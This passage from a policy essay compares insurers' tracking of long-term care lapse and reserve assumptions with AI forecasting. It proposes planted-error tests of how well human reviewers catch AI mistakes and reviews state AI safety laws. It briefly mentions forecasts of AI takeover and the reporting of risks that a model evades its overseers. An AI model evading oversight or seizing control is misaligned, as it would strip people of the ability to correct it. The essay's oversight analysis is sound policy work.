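| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
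| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | 2026 |

An actuary would recognize Todd's explanation for his own misses. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which amounts to weighting them equally. That was reasonable with about a year of data, and he had corrected it by the end of 2025.

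These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than they look, because they all come from the same burst of progress. That makes them closer to one surprise than to four, as with the insurers whose customers all kept their policies. Forecasts of AI's wider effects did better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts regularly, so outsiders can follow the revisions. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The post opened with a reminder that the group had promised to revise in both directions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on August 16 that their dates had hardly changed and that they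 felt "somewhat more confident".

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

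The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The Society of Actuaries' model had similarly treated the lapse rates that later occurred as practically impossible. In both cases the forecasters had more data and better methods than before, but their range of outcomes was still too narrow.

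A forecaster who revises this sharply may also be over-reacting. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of it throughout that range, AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times. One version of Lifland and colleagues' calculation uses 1.2 for May 2026, so at the low end little would have changed since then. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these start from the same recent data, and the researchers had not yet worked out why their main model had failed.

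Other people changed their views at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions, including that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Most of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz also included a section on the skeptics and said there were many of them.

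### Whether institutions set the pace

Fast progress in AI need not mean fast change in society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but they expect that transformation to go only as fast as people and organizations change. In their example, even if AI finds new drugs quickly, clinical trials take years, and someone has to change the rules and testing methods before patients benefit.

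They also doubt that progress is as general as the forecasts imply. AI has improved fastest at tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This matters for the November forecasts, which depend on AI automating research. They plan to repeat the tests with newer agents, since the ones they tested will soon be out of date.

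Narayanan and Kapoor have been careful about evidence that seems to favor them. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and not a separate species. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that August, some took it as support for this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told those readers that they might have misunderstood the argument, which didn't depend on how one model turned out. Their caution was sound, since by Todd's figures anyone who took GPT-5 as the start of a slowdown would have been badly wrong within a year.

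Their position fits the record on jobs and output so far. It would be good news about slow risks, because a change that takes decades leaves time to gather evidence and respond. But it also makes a behavioral assumption, that organizations will keep changing slowly when their competitors adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down this resistance to change. The evidence on checking suggests that who is right depends on the setting. A hospital needs regulators' approval to change how it tests a drug, while a programmer can turn off Claude Code's permission prompts on their own. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of its interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

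## Tracking assumptions in insurance and in AI forecasting

Forecasts of slowly emerging AI risks depend on assumptions about what people will do, such as how many of an AI system's mistakes a reviewer will catch. These assumptions can be wrong for years before anyone notices. Insurers have had this problem for decades, and since 2000 they and their regulators have tried several ways to catch bad assumptions sooner, with mixed results.

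### Pooled studies

Insurers' lapse assumptions are now close to actual lapse rates. For Milliman's *2024 report on survey of long-term care insurance valuation*, Spector, Kempen and Pollock (2024) asked 20 insurers what they assumed when testing their reserves. Most of those that gave an ultimate lapse rate put it between 0.5% and 1%, and none assumed more than 2%. Over the previous three years, 41% had cut the assumption again and 18% had raised it.

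Studies that pool many companies' data probably deserve only part of the credit, because large insurers now have decades of their own records. None of the 20 insurers named the Society of Actuaries' pooled data as its source for claims. Half used their own data, and the rest relied at least partly on consultants, who may privately pool some data. All of them tracked deaths, but 55% had noticed that their records missed some, an old flaw that makes lapses look too high.

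Pooled studies can also take years to affect reserve rules. In 2016 regulators asked the actuarial profession for new tables of deaths and lapses to use in setting minimum reserves. The American Academy of Actuaries published the resulting *Long-Term Care Insurance Mortality and Lapse Study* in November 2021. According to an NAIC agenda (2023), regulators were still discussing in the summer of 2023 how to write the tables into the rules.

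### Required margins

The rate stability rules forced insurers to add a margin to premiums, but the margin was small compared with the errors. Reserves must also be large enough for "moderately adverse" conditions. Ahrens and Andersen (2018), regulators from Nebraska and Minnesota, wrote in *Actuarial Guideline 51 Impacts to Regulatory View of Current Predominating LTC Industry Risks* that an insurer can meet this requirement by building caution into each assumption or by showing that the reserve is still sufficient when each assumption turns out worse.

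About half of the insurers in Milliman's survey built no explicit margin into their assumptions. For lapses, 47% had no margin, down from 67% in 2021, though a different mix of companies answered. For the speed at which claims end, the assumption that cost Genworth $460 million in 2016, 73% had none. Some of these companies may run the sensitivity tests instead. The Academy told regulators in its *Accounting Interpretation Request* that it had seen "some diversity in practice" in how insurers read the rules, so a reader can't tell how much caution a given reserve contains.

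### Yearly revision

GE's insurance unit could keep old assumptions in its investor accounts as long as it passed a yearly test. In August 2018 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-12* (2018) to end that arrangement. An insurer must now review its forecasts of claims, deaths and lapses at least once a year, changing them if they no longer fit, and update the interest rate used to discount future claims at every reporting date. The rule took effect in 2023 for large insurers and in 2025 for small ones.

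FASB also dropped the margin for adverse deviation from these reserves. This makes the estimates easier to check against data, because a hidden margin can absorb several years of bad results before anyone has to admit that the estimate was wrong.

The reserve changes when the rule took effect are weak evidence about behavioral assumptions, because interest rates caused much of the change. For most insurers, the new discount rate was lower than the old one. Lowering the rate from 6% to 4% raises today's value of a $40,000 claim due in 15 years from $16,700 to $22,200, even if the claims forecast stays the same. One large insurer's retained earnings fell by $2 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Long-Duration Targeted Improvements and Resegmentation Impact Summary*, partly because gains moved from one line of its accounts to another. Genworth told investors in *Long-duration targeted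 improvements* that the change did not affect its cash flows or its results under state rules.

The effect of the yearly reviews is easier to see. *How LDTI shapes insurance income statements*, from the accounting firm Crowe, reports that revised assumptions now appear as separate, sometimes large, jumps or drops in earnings. Genworth's $227 million loss after its first review is an example.

It is less clear that insurers now check their data more often. In 2021, two years before the rule took effect, every company in Milliman's survey already monitored its assumptions at least once a year, though by then they knew the rule was coming. The reform probably did more to show investors the revisions than to make actuaries check. Managers still choose the new assumptions, so they can still be optimistic, but investors now see their choices every year.

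### A separate test for long-term care

An insurer with several products could cover a shortage in its long-term care reserves with a surplus elsewhere, and regulators might never see the shortage. The NAIC's *Actuarial Guideline LI*, adopted in 2017, requires any company that insures more than 10,000 people for long-term care to test those reserves separately, starting with its year-end 2017 accounts. The company can still offset a shortage with a surplus from other products if it has tested all its significant business with cash-flow projections, but regulators see the separate result first.

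The guideline also requires an actuary to document the lapse rates assumed in the test and the evidence for them, explain why any outside claims data apply to the company's own customers, and document any significant changes since the year before. The forecast can include future premium increases only if management has approved a state-by-state plan for them and is very likely to carry it out.

For the end of 2018, regulators required companies to repeat the test without any morbidity improvement, then without premium increases that states hadn't approved, and then with a cap on investment returns. Companies also had to value eight sample policies using the same lapse rate, death rates and interest rate, so any difference between two companies' answers comes from their claims forecasts.

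Regulators from several states read all 50 reports for the first year. In ThinkAdvisor's *AG 51 Gives State Regulators a Window Into LTCI Issuer Finances* (2019), Andersen put the industry's total reserves at about $140 billion. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge the guideline. About 80% of the companies that Spector and colleagues surveyed said the guideline had not changed how they test reserves, and most of the others had only added documentation. About half of all respondents held extra reserves because of some test, but no earlier figure exists for comparison.

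Maine's regulator got a larger result by having the forecast redone. In May 2018, a few months after the guideline took effect, it opened a special examination of Unum, which had stopped selling individual long-term care policies in 2009, and hired Milliman to make an independent projection. Unum held $9.2 billion in long-term care reserves, and Milliman's best estimate of what it needed was $11.3 billion. The shortfall was 23% of what Unum held, according to the Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Report of Examination* (2020). Because the shortfall exceeded the company's $1.8 billion in capital and surplus, the bureau allowed Unum to add the money over seven years.

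Unum's executives maintained that the reserves were already adequate, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Unum Says It Can Afford a Big LTCI Reserve Increase* (2020), but they agreed to more cautious assumptions about interest rates, future health and how long people over 90 would live. According to the bureau's *Report of Financial Examination* (2025), the calculated shortfall had shrunk to $1.6 billion by the end of 2023, mainly because of changes in interest rates, the number of policyholders and premium increases, and Unum had covered all of it three years early. The timing suggests that the guideline prompted the examination, but regulators can examine an insurer without such a guideline.

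### Whether the optimism moved

A company under pressure may respond to a strict test of one assumption by loosening another. Milliman's survey shows little sign of this among long-term care insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, 30% of the insurers that answered lowered the morbidity improvement they assumed, and none raised it. The share that counted on premium increases beyond the next round of requests fell from 63% to 44%. The average interest rate used in the tests rose from 4.6% to 4.9%, but only eight companies reported a rate, and market rates had risen too.

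Life insurance and annuities look less reassuring. In a draft rule, the NAIC (2024) warned that insurers might make reinsurance deals that "materially lower the amount of reserves" and release money that should protect their policyholders. The resulting *Actuarial Guideline LV* (2025) makes insurers test the reserves behind such deals. Regulators gave the guideline final approval in August 2025, and the first results were due with that year's accounts (Shah and Helge, 2025, *Actuarial Guideline 55*). These deals suggest that companies look for ways to hold smaller reserves when reserves are expensive, though nothing links the deals to the stricter long-term care test, which covers a different product.

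### Writing an AI assumption down

Someone forecasting a slow AI risk can start with the easiest part of Guideline LI, which is writing down every behavioral assumption with its source. An entry might read, "Reviewers will catch 80% of serious errors in AI-written work, based on one trial with 100 errors at one company." An actuary in 1990 who had to write "10% a year, based on Medigap" would also have had to explain why customers with far more to lose by leaving would leave at the same rate.

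The entry should give the assumption as a best estimate and list any safety margin separately, so that nobody can use the margin to excuse a wrong estimate. Recording assumptions this way takes little time, but critics can later quote them against the forecaster. It can also become routine paperwork, as Guideline LI seems to have done at many insurers.

Next to each assumption, the forecaster should name data that would contradict it and that could arrive within months. For assumptions about reviewers, the best test is probably to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers find. The number of errors reviewers report is a much worse measure, because it can fall while more harm gets through.

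Planting errors takes staff time, and one might slip through into a real product or a patient's file. Reviewers who know about the tests may also pay more attention and so catch more errors than they usually would. If nobody can name any data that would count against an assumption, the forecaster should at least record that. This will be the case for many assumptions about trust in institutions or human judgment.

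### An invented example

The following company and its numbers are invented. A forecast assumes that reviewers catch 80% of planted errors. Every quarter the company plants 100 new ones. If the true rate is 80%, reviewers will find 80 on average, but chance will typically move the count by about four in either direction. Statisticians call this typical variation the standard error, and here it is

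√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

The company has decided to act only if a result is at least two standard errors below 80%, which means 72 or fewer.

| Quarter | Errors caught out of 100 | Standard errors below 80%, this quarter alone | Catch rate so far | Standard errors below 80%, all quarters so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.25 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 74 | 1.5 | 74.5% | 1.9 |
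| 3 | 73 | 1.75 | 74% | 2.6 |

A manager who judges each quarter alone sees three results within the normal range and keeps the 80% assumption. Over the three quarters combined, though, reviewers caught 222 of 300 errors, or 74%. With three times as many errors, the standard error shrinks to 2.3 points, so the same 6-point gap is 2.6 standard errors. If the true rate were 80%, a total this low would come up less than once in 100 times.

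Reviewers were forecast to miss 20 of every 100 errors, but the tests suggest that they miss 26. That six-point gap would mean 30% more errors get past them than forecast.

If the true rate is 74%, each quarterly test has only about a 37% chance of falling to 72 or below, so all three will pass about a quarter of the time. The manager may take the three passes as growing evidence for the 80% rate, even though each result was below it. Insurers could make the same mistake with lapses if they dismissed every year's shortfall as noise.

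The drop from 75 to 74 to 73 is almost no evidence of a decline by itself, because chance easily produces steps of one. The tests show that reviewers catch less than the forecast assumed, but not that they are getting worse.

The rule determines when to revise the estimate but not by how much. If the forecaster weights the original 80% by the 100 errors in its trial, the new estimate is (80 + 222) / 400, or 75.5%. If that weight is written down, a forecaster who wants to stay at 79% has to explain why the trial deserves more weight than the 300 later tests.

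### How much testing a trigger needs

A trigger works only if the tests are large enough. Suppose the true rate is 75%, 5 points below the forecast. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing this with the two-standard-error rule, the company needs to plant about 540 errors. At 100 a quarter, that takes well over a year, and the AI system will probably have changed by then.

Companies can detect a shortfall sooner by pooling their tests. If five companies each plant 60 errors and each finds about 74%, no single result is more than about 1.2 standard errors below the forecast, but the combined result is as strong as the one in the example. The companies would have to share figures that might embarrass them and publish the pooled results within months, rather than the five years that lapse studies have taken.

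Pooling can also mislead. A combined 74% could come from one company at 90% and another at 50%, and the two may do very different work. The companies should therefore report their results separately to whoever pools them, with a description of the work. An error in a shared figure does more damage as more companies use it.

### Who sets the assumption

AI forecasting can involve the same conflict of interest that GE's insurance unit had. A company that sells AI agents benefits if people believe the agents are well supervised, while a campaigner against the company benefits if they believe the opposite. It would be better for someone with no stake in the result to set the assumption about supervision, or at least to run the tests.

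Maine's examination of Unum shows what an outsider can add, but also that outsiders aren't reliably right. The shortfall Milliman calculated changed by almost half a billion dollars in five years, and much of that came from changes in interest rates and other conditions that nobody could have forecast well. An independent forecaster also costs money and knows less about the company than its own staff do. The arrangement fails most easily when the company picks the outsider, who may want to be hired again.

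### Offsetting assumptions

When a forecast gets worse, someone will usually propose a new optimistic assumption. In the invented example, suppose the AI makes 1,000 serious errors a year. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 200 get through, and if they catch 74%, 260 do. If the forecaster then adds an automatic filter that catches 23% of what the reviewers miss, the total falls back to about 200, which hides the drop in the reviewers' catch rate. GE's unit did much the same when it responded to rising claims by assuming that future customers would be healthier.

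The filter's benefit may be real, since the automatic checker in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands stopped 88% of the ones that human testers had allowed. But the forecaster should accept a new offsetting assumption only with its own evidence, such as a test of the filter on errors that this company's reviewers missed. Regulators asked insurers similar questions. Ahrens and Andersen asked whether the evidence for morbidity improvement came from insured people, what had caused the improvement, and whether the reserve would still be sufficient without it.

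A complete ban would be too strict, because some good news is true and evidence for it takes time to collect. Showing the result with and without the new assumption is a useful compromise, and insurers already do this for regulators. However, an optimistic assumption that nobody thought to list could still go unnoticed.

### Noise and gaming

The main objection to a fixed trigger is that a number chosen in advance will produce false alarms, and a company that wants to avoid setting off the trigger will be able to.

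Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 80% is correct and the company checks its pooled result every quarter for three years. With a trigger at two standard errors, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about one in 40 for a single check. To bring that chance back to about one in 40, the company would need a trigger near 2.6 standard errors, which the invented result barely reaches.

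The standard error may also be too small. If planted errors are harder to catch in some quarters than in others, so that the true catch rate varies by about 3 points from test to test, the combined result is only 2.1 standard errors below 80%. An honest analyst might then reasonably wait for another quarter's results.

The best reply is to keep the first response to a trigger small. A gap of two standard errors could require the company to run a larger test, and only a second low result would require it to revise the forecast. The CMI's threshold for reviewing its life expectancy model works much like this, and a review can end with no change. Waiting for certainty also delays corrections, as the ONS's late revisions show.

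The objection that companies could game the tests is harder to answer. A company could plant obvious errors, warn the reviewers or run fewer tests. With only 25 planted errors a quarter, the standard error is 8 points, so the company would take no action even if reviewers caught as few as 65%. It could also announce that the reviewers' job had changed and restart the count.

Some of these moves are preventable. The rule can require a minimum number of planted errors, and someone outside the company can write them and choose when to plant them. The company should have to publish a reason for restarting the count. A determined company could still get around these measures, but judgment without a trigger is even easier to manipulate. When GE's unit changed its method, outsiders had no earlier promise to compare it with, whereas they could see a company abandon a published trigger.

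### What AI laws would collect

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which explain how a company will judge whether its models are dangerous and what it will do if they are. California's SB 53 made these frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The law requires each framework to describe the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its precautions, and "any criteria that trigger updates" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

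This is close to tracking assumptions, but the thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than how people use it. The word "any" also lets a company have no criteria.

New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework.

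That gives the framework some force, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A developer could face consequences for breaking a promise such as "we will revise our oversight if reviewers catch fewer than 75% of planted errors", but it has little to fear if it writes only "we regularly assess human oversight".

The Illinois General Assembly went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, it requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with such a requirement.

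| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models | every 3 months | every 3 months | every 3 months |
| First yearly public report that combines incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | no | no | yearly from 2028 |
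| How often human reviewers catch errors | not required | not required | not required |

None of the three laws would have revealed the problem in the invented example. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a "single incident". If 1,000 companies each lost $2 million to AI errors that their reviewers had missed, the total would be $2 billion, with no single incident to report. The combined incident reports resemble a pooled study, but they cover sudden events.

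The quarterly summaries could come closest. They cover the risks from a developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. To assess this risk seriously, a developer would need to know how often its staff catch mistakes. But the laws let the developer decide what to measure, require only a summary, and exempt the summaries from public records requests. Much of this secrecy is reasonable, since the details could help an attacker. Insurance regulators also keep the long-term care tests confidential, but they receive the full text.

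An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had followed the law and its own framework. If the framework contained a trigger for revising an assumption, the auditor could check whether the developer had followed it. Otherwise, the auditor would have little reason to ask whether the reviewers still read anything. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the copy it gives the state. The developer also chooses the auditor, whereas in Maine the regulator chose Milliman. A federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the auditors, which might make it harder for developers to find a lenient one. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

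The lawmakers focused on disasters rather than slow risks, and there are good reasons to start there. A single incident is easier to define and prove than a gradual loss of attention. Reporting rules also cost money, and lawmakers who asked for data on every possible harm would probably get a great deal of paperwork. California's yearly review won't widen the scope much, because officials must reconsider which models and developers the law covers but not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

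New York has the easiest route to better data. Its law creates an office that may consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency, so the office could ask developers for the number of errors planted and caught each quarter without waiting for a new law. The office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which took part in the Unum examination, so it could consult colleagues who have seen an insurer's assumptions tested.

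Even then, only developers would report to the office. They can test their own staff, and some can see how often customers approve an agent's actions. The hospitals, banks and software companies whose employees do most of the checking have no duty to report under any of these laws.
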